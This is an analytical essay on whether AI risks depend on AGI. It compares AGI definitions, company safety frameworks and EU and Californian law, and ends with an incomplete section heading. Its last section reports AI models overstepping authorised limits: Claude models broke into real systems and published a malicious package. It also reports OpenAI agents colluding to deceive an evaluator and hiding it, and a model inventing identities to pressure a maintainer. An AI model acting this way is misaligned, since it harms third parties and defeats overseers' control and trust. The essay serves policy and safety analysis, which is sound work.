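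Whether an attack needed AGI can depend on whose date for AGI's arrival an investigator accepts, even when the criminals, the software and the damage are the same. Suppose, in two imaginary attacks, criminals used GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to shut down a chain of hospitals in August 2026, and used Astra to shut down a better-defended chain in October. On Legg's view neither attack needed AGI, because AGI did not exist. On Huang's view AGI arrived in September, so the October attack might have needed it, and an investigator would have to work out whether Sol could have done the same job. If Chen and colleagues are right, AGI was here by February, so the investigator would have to compare both attacks with what still older models could do.

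The choice of definition also affects how the test classifies harms that haven't happened. A scenario passes only if the least capable system that could cause it would count as AGI, so fewer scenarios pass under a stricter definition. Suppose an AI takeover would require a system about halfway between Legg's minimal and full AGI. The scenario passes if AGI means minimal AGI, because no system below that level could cause a takeover, but it fails if AGI means full AGI, because a less capable system would be enough.

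The stricter someone's definition of AGI, the fewer risks they will count as AGI risks, even if they are just as worried as everyone else. Under Hassabis's standard, a system could be capable of running every company and army in the world and still not be AGI because it had never invented a new kind of painting. Almost no harm it caused would then count as an AGI risk. Under Chen and colleagues' standard, any harm that older models couldn't have caused might count.

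### Dangerous abilities can come first

AI doesn't improve at everything at the same rate, so a single line is a convenient but imprecise way to divide systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point out of 100 for a sense of rhythm and one for musical judgment. A system with full marks for everything else would score 98, so it wouldn't be AGI under their definition, but it would be about as dangerous as one that scored 100.

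They also list several types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. "Cyberwarfare AI" could design and carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure such as electricity grids. "Self-Sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its own existence. This last type poses the biggest problem for the AGI-only test, because it closely resembles the runaway system that Transformer gave as an example of a risk that relies on AGI.

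*Superintelligence Strategy*, which has the same lead author, treats AI that can do the work of hackers and virologists as a separate threat from superintelligence, with different remedies. It proposes that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. To stop terrorists from getting dangerous AI, it proposes tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and blocking harmful requests.

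Its list of possible superweapons includes a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where nuclear submarines are. Nuclear states rely on hidden submarines to retaliate if an enemy destroys their other weapons, so a state that thought its submarines were exposed might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The AI would have to be extraordinarily good at interpreting sensor data, but might not need to be good at anything else.

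Astra is a real but less dramatic example of uneven ability. OpenAI says it is its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks, and that in testing it used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. Yet it scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that measures whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores don't prove that Astra is better at hacking than at office work, but they suggest that a system could become dangerous in one domain while still making many mistakes at ordinary work.

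The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion of AGI held at the US Capitol in September 2025 among about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. One speaker described AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another described "deception machines" that could keep governments and armies permanently confused about what was happening. A third defined AGI as a system that greatly speeds up AI research. These are three different systems that could arrive in any order, and a deception machine might not be able to program at all.

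Speakers expected the abilities behind such systems to emerge "unevenly and piecemeal", and some warned that even partial progress in reasoning might let non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The report concludes that the risks don't depend on a single milestone, and recommends that the US government watch for particular abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods. These are informed opinions from one meeting, so they are better evidence of what officials and experts worry about than of what AI will do.

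One argument for keeping a single line is that AI abilities tend to rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many of them to be highly correlated with the computing power used in training, and the speakers at the Capitol thought that better reasoning would lead to many of the other abilities. If so, general ability might be a decent proxy for danger. But it will miss a system that is unusually good at virology for its level, which is the kind of system a safety rule most needs to catch.

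Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) tried to solve the problem by replacing the line with a grid. One axis rates performance, from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". The other separates narrow systems from general ones. The paper rates autonomy separately. On this grid, a chess engine can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot can be general but only emerging. "Competent AGI" is the closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

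A grid lets a tester identify which kind of system a scenario needs instead of answering yes or no. The submarine tracker would be superhuman but narrow, while a takeover might need a general system at the expert level with a lot of autonomy. The grid is an improvement, but two systems at the same general level can still differ in the one skill that matters. Aguilera Briones adds that the 2023 scheme described what future tests should be like but didn't supply them, so people could still disagree about where a system belongs.

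### Does AGI distract people from other harms?

Some critics object to the whole subject of AGI. Mueller (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues that AGI is too poorly defined to be a practical research goal and draws effort away from better-defined goals that people could achieve soon. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of the experts preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. That preference about what to build doesn't show that worrying about AGI is a distraction, and some of the 77% may have held it because they were worried about AGI.

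In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no level of ability at which AI suddenly transforms the world, because its effects depend on people turning it into products and on organisations learning to use them, which can take decades. A government would therefore learn very little about what to do next from an announcement that AGI had arrived. This argument is convincing for unemployment, since employers take a long time to reorganise their work, but less so for cyberattacks, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out.

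Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) assessed the quality of academic work on AI and existential risk. They searched two large databases in September 2024 for peer-reviewed papers and kept 81 of the 233 results after removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit. They describe the literature as full of "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of tipping points. Many of the papers define dangerous AI by its resemblance to people, and one predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few discuss who would own such systems or what infrastructure they would need.

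The review is good evidence that much of the published literature is weak, but it can't rule out better arguments elsewhere. Bareis and colleagues excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they note dominate this debate. They also searched for existential risk and uncontrollable AI in general, so their criticism doesn't apply only to AGI.

They believe talk of extinction has also affected policy. One of their examples is SB 1047, a Californian bill that aimed to reduce catastrophic harms from AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The governor vetoed it. Critics said that such bills steer lawmakers towards speculative threats and away from the problems AI is already causing. But the bill would also have required safety testing and made companies legally liable, and rules like those could help with more ordinary problems.

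The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about an AI catastrophe reduces concern about AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

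This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, at least for the public. People can apparently worry about two things at once. But survey respondents don't have to choose between concerns, whereas legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. AGI could still crowd out other subjects in those institutions, and the experiments didn't test whether it does.

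The AGI-only test could reduce such a distraction or make it worse. People may already face harms that fail the test, so applying it can draw attention to the present. But if officials take "AGI risks" to mean "the serious risks", they may neglect a harm simply because it doesn't need AGI.

### Can a vague line still be useful?

A vague definition of AGI could still sort the clear cases, just as people can tell that Everest is a mountain without knowing exactly how high a hill must be to count as one.

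The submarine tracker can't write a letter or plan a holiday, so Legg, Hassabis and Chen would presumably all agree that it isn't AGI. If it could lead to a nuclear war, that risk doesn't depend on AGI, whichever definition is right.

The month-long national blackout is a borderline case. Suppose that causing it would take an AI with exactly Astra's abilities, and that no weaker AI or group of people could do it at a realistic cost. Huang would call it an AGI-only risk, but Legg wouldn't, because he thinks AGI hasn't arrived and Astra could cause the blackout anyway. More research on the electricity grid or more tests of Astra's hacking skills wouldn't settle the matter, since Huang and Legg could agree about all the results. A tester could report both verdicts, or could leave out the term AGI and say that the blackout requires a system able to break into hundreds of well-protected networks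 without human guidance. Grid operators would probably find that description more useful than either verdict.

Scenarios that clearly depend on AGI are much harder to find. To pass the test under every definition, a scenario would have to require a system that meets Hassabis's standard. Even a takeover, which has the best claim to need AGI, probably doesn't. It might take planning, hacking and persuasion beyond any human's ability, but the system wouldn't have to rival Mozart or win at gymnastics. A takeover could therefore pass the test under a loose definition of AGI and fail under the strictest one, so anyone who says that a takeover is possible only with AGI has to specify which definition they are using.

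## How companies and laws screen for risks that are new

Companies and legislators have to act before Huang and Legg agree about AGI, and most don't try to settle the question. They ask whether a harm is new, meaning that people couldn't have caused it with earlier tools. This test requires a cutoff date for "earlier" but no definition of AGI. It also sorts risks differently from the AGI-only test and excludes some of the risks that most plausibly require AGI.

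### OpenAI's five criteria

The first version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), explained that the company was becoming more careful as its systems got closer to AGI. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still gives AGI as the company's mission, but its criteria for choosing risks don't refer to AGI.

Under the framework, OpenAI tests its strongest models for a short list of dangerous capabilities and promises safeguards before it releases a model that has them. The list has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability gets onto it only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

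1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway from the AI to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI, which means the most capable models of the day.
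5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible way to put things right.

Suppose a person with a basic technical background makes a known pathogen with a chatbot's help and releases it in several cities, killing thousands. This scenario is plausible, and OpenAI can measure how much a model helps with each of five stages, from having the idea to releasing the pathogen. The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition, and irreversible.

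Whether the attack is net new depends on who carries it out. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if people could not have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The Soviet Union, which had a large biological weapons programme in the 1980s, could have carried out the same attack without a chatbot. The novice could not, so the novice's attack is net new, even though the pathogen and the number of deaths are not.

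The criterion gives 2021 as an example of a baseline year for existing tools, presumably because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In the biological category, the year is a fixed part of the threshold. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to 2021 tools, such as search engines, textbooks and journals.

The net new criterion is much easier to meet than the AGI-only test. Any risk that passes the AGI-only test is also net new, because a harm that is impossible without AGI is impossible with the tools of 2021. But a net new risk doesn't have to depend on AGI, as the novice shows. A risk also has to meet the other four criteria, and an AGI-only risk could fail any of them. For example, if AGI slowly took over most jobs and most decisions, the harm would not be instantaneous, and it could still be remedied for at least the first few years.

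The fifth criterion mainly excludes slow harms, and persuasion may be one of them. The first version of the framework tracked a model's ability to change people's minds. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

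The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". Many of the remedies for persuasion do have to come from society, as OpenAI argues, but this doesn't remove the company's responsibility. thezvi also points out that the old Critical threshold described content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief. If a model could do that, the harm might be very hard to reverse, because the people who would have to reverse it would be among those it had persuaded.

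### Two levels of danger

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. A High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical one could open pathways that have no precedent. For biological risks, a model is High if it enables novices to create known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst agents on the US government's list, such as smallpox and anthrax, or if it can make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help.

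A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development because it could do harm inside the company. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first had to apply the upper threshold in 2026. On August 7 it determined that Astra might have reached Critical for cybersecurity, and on September 1 it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it launched the model with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported. The rating and the slogan came from unrelated judgments. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its hacking ability alone, and would have done so even if the model had been useless at everything else.

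The promise to halt development proved hard to check. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued training on a smaller scale under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. That could count as keeping the promise or as stretching it, because the framework had never defined a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in the newsletter ailabwatch in 2025, had argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance.

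Another weakness appeared once a model had reached the top of the scale, because a route to harm can be unprecedented only once. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is also rated Critical for cybersecurity, as is the smaller Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suggests that OpenAI should perhaps have a higher level to test for, because the rating no longer distinguishes between models that have already reached it. The outside testers disagreed about whether the new model was better at hacking than the old one, and the framework gives OpenAI no particular reason to find out.

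### Why self-improvement is on the list and autonomy is not

AI self-improvement is the tracked category closest to AGI, and it fits the criteria less neatly than a pathogen does. Models could plausibly speed up AI research until new abilities and dangers appear faster than OpenAI can detect them. The company can also measure some of this ability, with tests that, according to thezvi, include finding out why an experiment at OpenAI failed and cutting the time it takes to train a small language model.

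OpenAI's thresholds are unusually concrete. A model is High if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. At that speed, an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024.

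Severity is harder to establish because self-improvement doesn't harm anyone directly. The danger is that it would make other risks, including loss of control, develop too fast for the people monitoring them to keep up. The "net new" criterion is too easy to meet because self-improvement, like loss of control, always counts as new when the baseline is a world without AI. OpenAI avoids this problem in its thresholds by using its own researchers in 2024 as the baseline, so the framework has different baselines for different categories. On the last criterion, OpenAI says only that the risk is "potentially irremediable".

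Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework grouped it with self-improvement and self-copying under "model autonomy". In 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category and moved the other two to a second tier of "research categories", explaining that their threat models were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories get. The second tier also includes deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards.

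This reason is fair, since a company can't set a threshold for something it doesn't know how to test, but it concerns measurement rather than danger. The result is odd under the AGI-only test. The second tier includes acting alone for long periods, copying itself, hiding its abilities and disabling safeguards, which are most of what a system would need for a takeover, the scenario most likely to depend on AGI.

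OpenAI's reasons for the split are also a little inconsistent. It puts some abilities in the second tier because they do no direct harm and only weaken the safeguards against other risks. Self-improvement is in the first tier, even though it also does no direct harm and its main danger is that it weakens oversight.

OpenAI still addresses the abilities in its second tier. For long-range autonomy, it plans to require a report on its safeguards against misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. The framework warns that a model able to both hack and act alone might escape the company's own monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to manage. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) went further, saying that the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness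 Framework".

### Meta's version

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, partly informed its criteria. Meta had four criteria: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The only OpenAI criterion missing from Meta's list is "measurable", but Meta's "plausible" criterion partly covers it by asking for a threat scenario that testers can simulate. Meta also starts from outcomes, such as a successful attack on a company, and works back to the capabilities that would enable them, whereas OpenAI starts from capabilities.

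Starting from outcomes makes it easier to see what "new" refers to. One of Meta's outcomes is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a large company's network that follows best security practices, for example to demand a ransom. Criminals were already holding large companies to ransom in 2021, so the new part is the automation. A tester who left automation out of the description and wrote "a criminal group shuts down a well-protected company" would have much more trouble showing that the outcome was net new. The net new test is therefore as sensitive to wording as the AGI-only test.

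*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. OpenAI got 33% and Meta 21%. The scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company with good internal practices but a vague document would do badly.

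Stelling and colleagues complain that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the categories they exclude fail to meet them. This seems right about persuasion. OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and refers to its definition of severe harm, but it doesn't name the criterion they fail. The complaint is less fair about nuclear weapons, because OpenAI explains at some length that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

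The Canadian company Cohere says it excludes the risks of autonomy and self-replication because the methods for studying whether they will lead to real harm are not yet mature. OpenAI gives a similar reason for putting autonomy in its second tier. A company can explain an exclusion clearly and still exclude a risk mainly because it is hard to study.

In the same assessment, almost every company scored zero for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. No list of criteria can fill this gap, because someone has to think of a harm before anyone can ask whether it is net new.

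### What has changed since 2025

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated to 2023. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one before the update. In November, OpenAI was still assessing new models in the same three tracked categories, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

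It has, however, published a second framework alongside the first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out on May 28, 2026, sets out how the company meets its obligations under European and Californian law. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now has two lists:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
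|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with the law |
| Smallest harm it is mainly about | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Self-improvement | Its own category | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | Second tier, except self-improvement | Yes |

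The law brought back manipulation as a risk category a year after OpenAI dropped it, but the new category has no working thresholds. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will probably do more good than testing beforehand.

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers, which it also describes as exploratory except for the parts about self-improvement. At the second tier, a model is broadly equivalent to a human expert at complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. At the third, it is better than the best human experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can hide what it is doing even from people who read its reasoning. Apart from the ability to avoid detection, the second tier is close to METR's definition of AGI and the third to the one in OpenAI's charter. A company that describes loss of control in terms of capabilities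 therefore seems to end up describing AGI, without using the term.

### Old baselines and moving ones

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, becomes less useful every year. In 2025 it was still fairly easy to imagine a novice with only those tools, and to recruit study participants who had hardly used a chatbot. By now most students have used chatbots for years and search engines answer questions with AI, so a control group can only partly reproduce how people worked in 2021. Defences have also changed, so a comparison that pairs attackers from 2021 with hospitals and spam filters from 2026, or the reverse, describes a situation that never existed.

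A fixed baseline also stops distinguishing one release from another. Suppose a novice's chance of success was 1% with the tools of 2021, is 5% with models that anyone can already download, and would be 6% with a new model. With the new model, the novice would be six times as likely to succeed as in 2021, but only 1.2 times as likely as with the models already available. The first ratio is a good measure of how much danger AI has created, and the second is a good measure of what withholding this one model would achieve.

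Every company can use the second number, so risk can grow through small increases that each look acceptable (the "boiling frog" problem). Avoiding this is the best reason to keep an old baseline despite its faults.

OpenAI's biological threshold stays tied to 2021, so a model that meets it is rated High even if rival models are just as capable. But OpenAI may relax the safeguards required by that rating if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

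The last condition prevents OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's, but it doesn't prevent safeguards from declining overall. If two careful companies had the same clause and a third company was careless, both careful companies could lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than the third's without breaking their word. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors, which several companies do, could collectively weaken standards over time.

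The condition about overall risk is supposed to stop this. But when a dangerous model is already on the market, one more will often seem to make little difference, so a company under commercial pressure would probably find the condition easy to meet.

### What "specific" means in European law

The EU's AI Act includes something that looks like the AGI-only test. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale. Companies whose models pose systemic risk have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing it.

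If "specific" means that only the most advanced models could cause the harm, this is the strict version of the test, applied to those models instead of AGI. Almost no risk would pass it, since biological weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda all existed before AI.

The baseline also moves, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model at the frontier in 2025 could therefore fall below it by 2027 while remaining just as dangerous. Legislators limited this effect by adding a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold stays the same unless the European Commission changes it.

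The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, applies the definition much more loosely. It lists specificity to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, but it requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People could cause all of these except loss of control without any AI.

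The Code's descriptions of these risks, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats almost word for word, explain this. A biological or cyber risk counts if the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could have. "Specific" therefore means roughly that advanced models make the risk much worse, not that the risk depends on them. This reading is sensible, because the strict one would have left the law with almost nothing to regulate, but it is far from the word's ordinary meaning.

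### What California leaves out

California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

The law defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the European law does. It covers only single incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

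SB 53 then excludes some harms that were possible without the model. The main exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model like those behind today's chatbots). For example, the risk from a chatbot reciting a textbook doesn't count.

California's exclusion is a net-new test, but it applies only to information. If a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, its developer can't use the exclusion by arguing that hackers could have done the same. The exclusion also sets no date, so the baseline moves as more information becomes public. A rival's release of a dangerous chatbot doesn't move the baseline by itself, because other models don't count as public sources. This avoids most of the problem with competitors, but a gap may remain because it is unclear what happens when someone posts a model's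 dangerous answer on an ordinary website.

### Two scenarios under four tests

In one hypothetical case, a novice makes a known pathogen with a chatbot's help and kills 300 people. In the example of gradual loss of control, most working-age people permanently lose the ability to earn a living over 30 years.

| Test | Novice kills 300 people | Most people lose their livelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-only test | Fails. A skilled group could do it without AGI | Probably passes, if the definition of AGI is not too strict |
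| OpenAI's five criteria | Fails on severity, but OpenAI tracks the capability because the same help could kill thousands | Fails. The harm is gradual, and governments could remedy much of it |
| EU AI Act and Code | Passes, if the model significantly lowers the barrier for novices | Arguable under the Act, but not one of the Code's four risks |
| California's SB 53 | Passes, if the help was expert-level and not already public | Fails. There is no single incident |

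The tests for new risks are good at catching sudden attacks that AI makes easier, but they mostly miss slow changes that may need AGI. The European law comes closest to covering both, because its definition of systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole and the Code calls for companies to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. It is unclear whether any company will identify unemployment as one of them.

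The first column also depends on what the chatbot did. If it only summarised a public manual, the novice could have got the same help in 2021, and the scenario would fail all four tests.

### The case for rules about AGI itself

Some experts think laws should single out AGI. In 2025 a panel led by the futurist Jerome Glenn wrote a report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, urged the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. It also proposed a global observatory to track progress towards AGI, a system for certifying that AGI is safe, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

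The panel's argument is that AGI could arrive within the decade, that it might act beyond human oversight, and that some of its effects could be impossible to undo, so governments need to agree on rules beforehand. The report lists six risks. Most of them don't pass the AGI-only test:

| Risk in the report | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|
| Irreversible consequences, with no way back to human control | Possibly, if the system resists. People could also become dependent on simpler AI |
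| Weapons of mass destruction | No |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | No |
| Concentration of power, inequality and instability | No, though permanent mass unemployment might |
| Existential risks | No for misuse. Possibly for a system that seeks power |
| Losing the extraordinary benefits of AGI | Yes, but only because the description mentions AGI |

Only the last one certainly passes, and for the same uninteresting reason as "a misaligned AGI releases a pathogen". The two that might pass are both versions of the takeover argument.

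This doesn't refute the panel, because a rule about AGI doesn't have to assume that the risks need AGI. A better argument for such a rule comes from the gap that Stelling and colleagues found. Lists of capabilities cover the harms that people have already thought of, and a system that could do nearly everything would probably create harms that nobody has thought of. A rule that applied to any sufficiently general system would cover those too. AGI could also make all six risks worse at the same time, and separate thresholds for biology and hacking might understate the combined danger.

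The usual objection to laws about AGI is that legislators would have to define it, which would give companies a strong reason to argue that their models fall just short. The EU's computing threshold is one way around this, because it covers general models without using the word AGI, and companies can calculate whether their models exceed it. But computing power is a crude measure of ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

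OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on superintelligence that are partly about general ability. According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, the limits would move as safety methods, cyber defences and human abilities improve, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough.

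OpenAI would measure models by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. It regards perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for models, but admits that such a score can't show whether a system is controllable. Perplexity also can't show which dangerous skills a model has, so it would have to be used alongside tests like those for hacking and biology.

This proposal uses human ability as its baseline, whereas the net-new test uses the tools of 2021. Human ability suits loss of control, because that risk depends on the gap between a system and its overseers. The proposal leaves open which people to compare against, and the limit would differ greatly between an average adult, the best expert in each field, and a team of experts with their own AI assistants.

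## Which AGI-linked behaviours existing systems already show

Takeover is the scenario that most plausibly requires AGI. The system would have to act against its operators' wishes, deceive them, and keep going after they responded. Being able to speed up AI research or break through strong security would also help. By December 2026, models that don't count as AGI under most definitions had done each of these things at least a little, except keep going after their operators responded.

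### Acting outside authorised limits

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each one, testers told Claude to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

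Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded its user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it worked out that the accounts were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

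In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because Claude kept calling the real internet a simulation. By September it had revised that view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the targets were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whichever way let it continue.

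Opus 4.7 is a milder case. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the prompts listed which systems were off limits, so the people who wrote the exercise are partly to blame. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because the model carried on in most reruns.

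Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as bad. In all four incidents the models pursued only the exercise they had been given, whereas in the usual takeover story a system has objectives of its own. The difference may be smaller than it seems. According to the theory of power-seeking, almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources, and Mythos 5 tried to get money because one step of its plan needed it.

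### Deceiving people

Anthropic found no concealment and no cooperation between models in those four incidents, but OpenAI's agents showed both when they breached Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the agents, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, were taking an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

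According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), a 40-member scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly studied the incident and found that the agents worked together over several days and many tests to deceive an evaluator, then hid the deception. The agents' written reasoning identified the actions as unauthorised, so their behaviour is hard to explain as a misunderstanding about what was real.

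Mythos 5 also deceived people outside the company in a separate test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. When the institute reran the test and told the model that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, the model often acknowledged the harm and continued anyway.

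The behaviour varies a lot between models. When Anthropic replayed that test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. In a simulated copy of the software-library incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. So this tendency doesn't simply rise with a model's ability, and training can reduce it. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

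OpenAI also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Journal* reported increased deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. This is weaker evidence than the break-ins because outsiders can't examine the tests, but it does show a company catching such a problem before release.

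Carlsmith predicted that if sophisticated systems would deceive people, simpler ones would do so clumsily first, and these episodes fit the prediction well. But the record contains only the attempts that somebody caught, so skilful deception would be missing from it. Anthropic's first search overlooked one of its four incidents, and its testing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

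### Speeding up AI research

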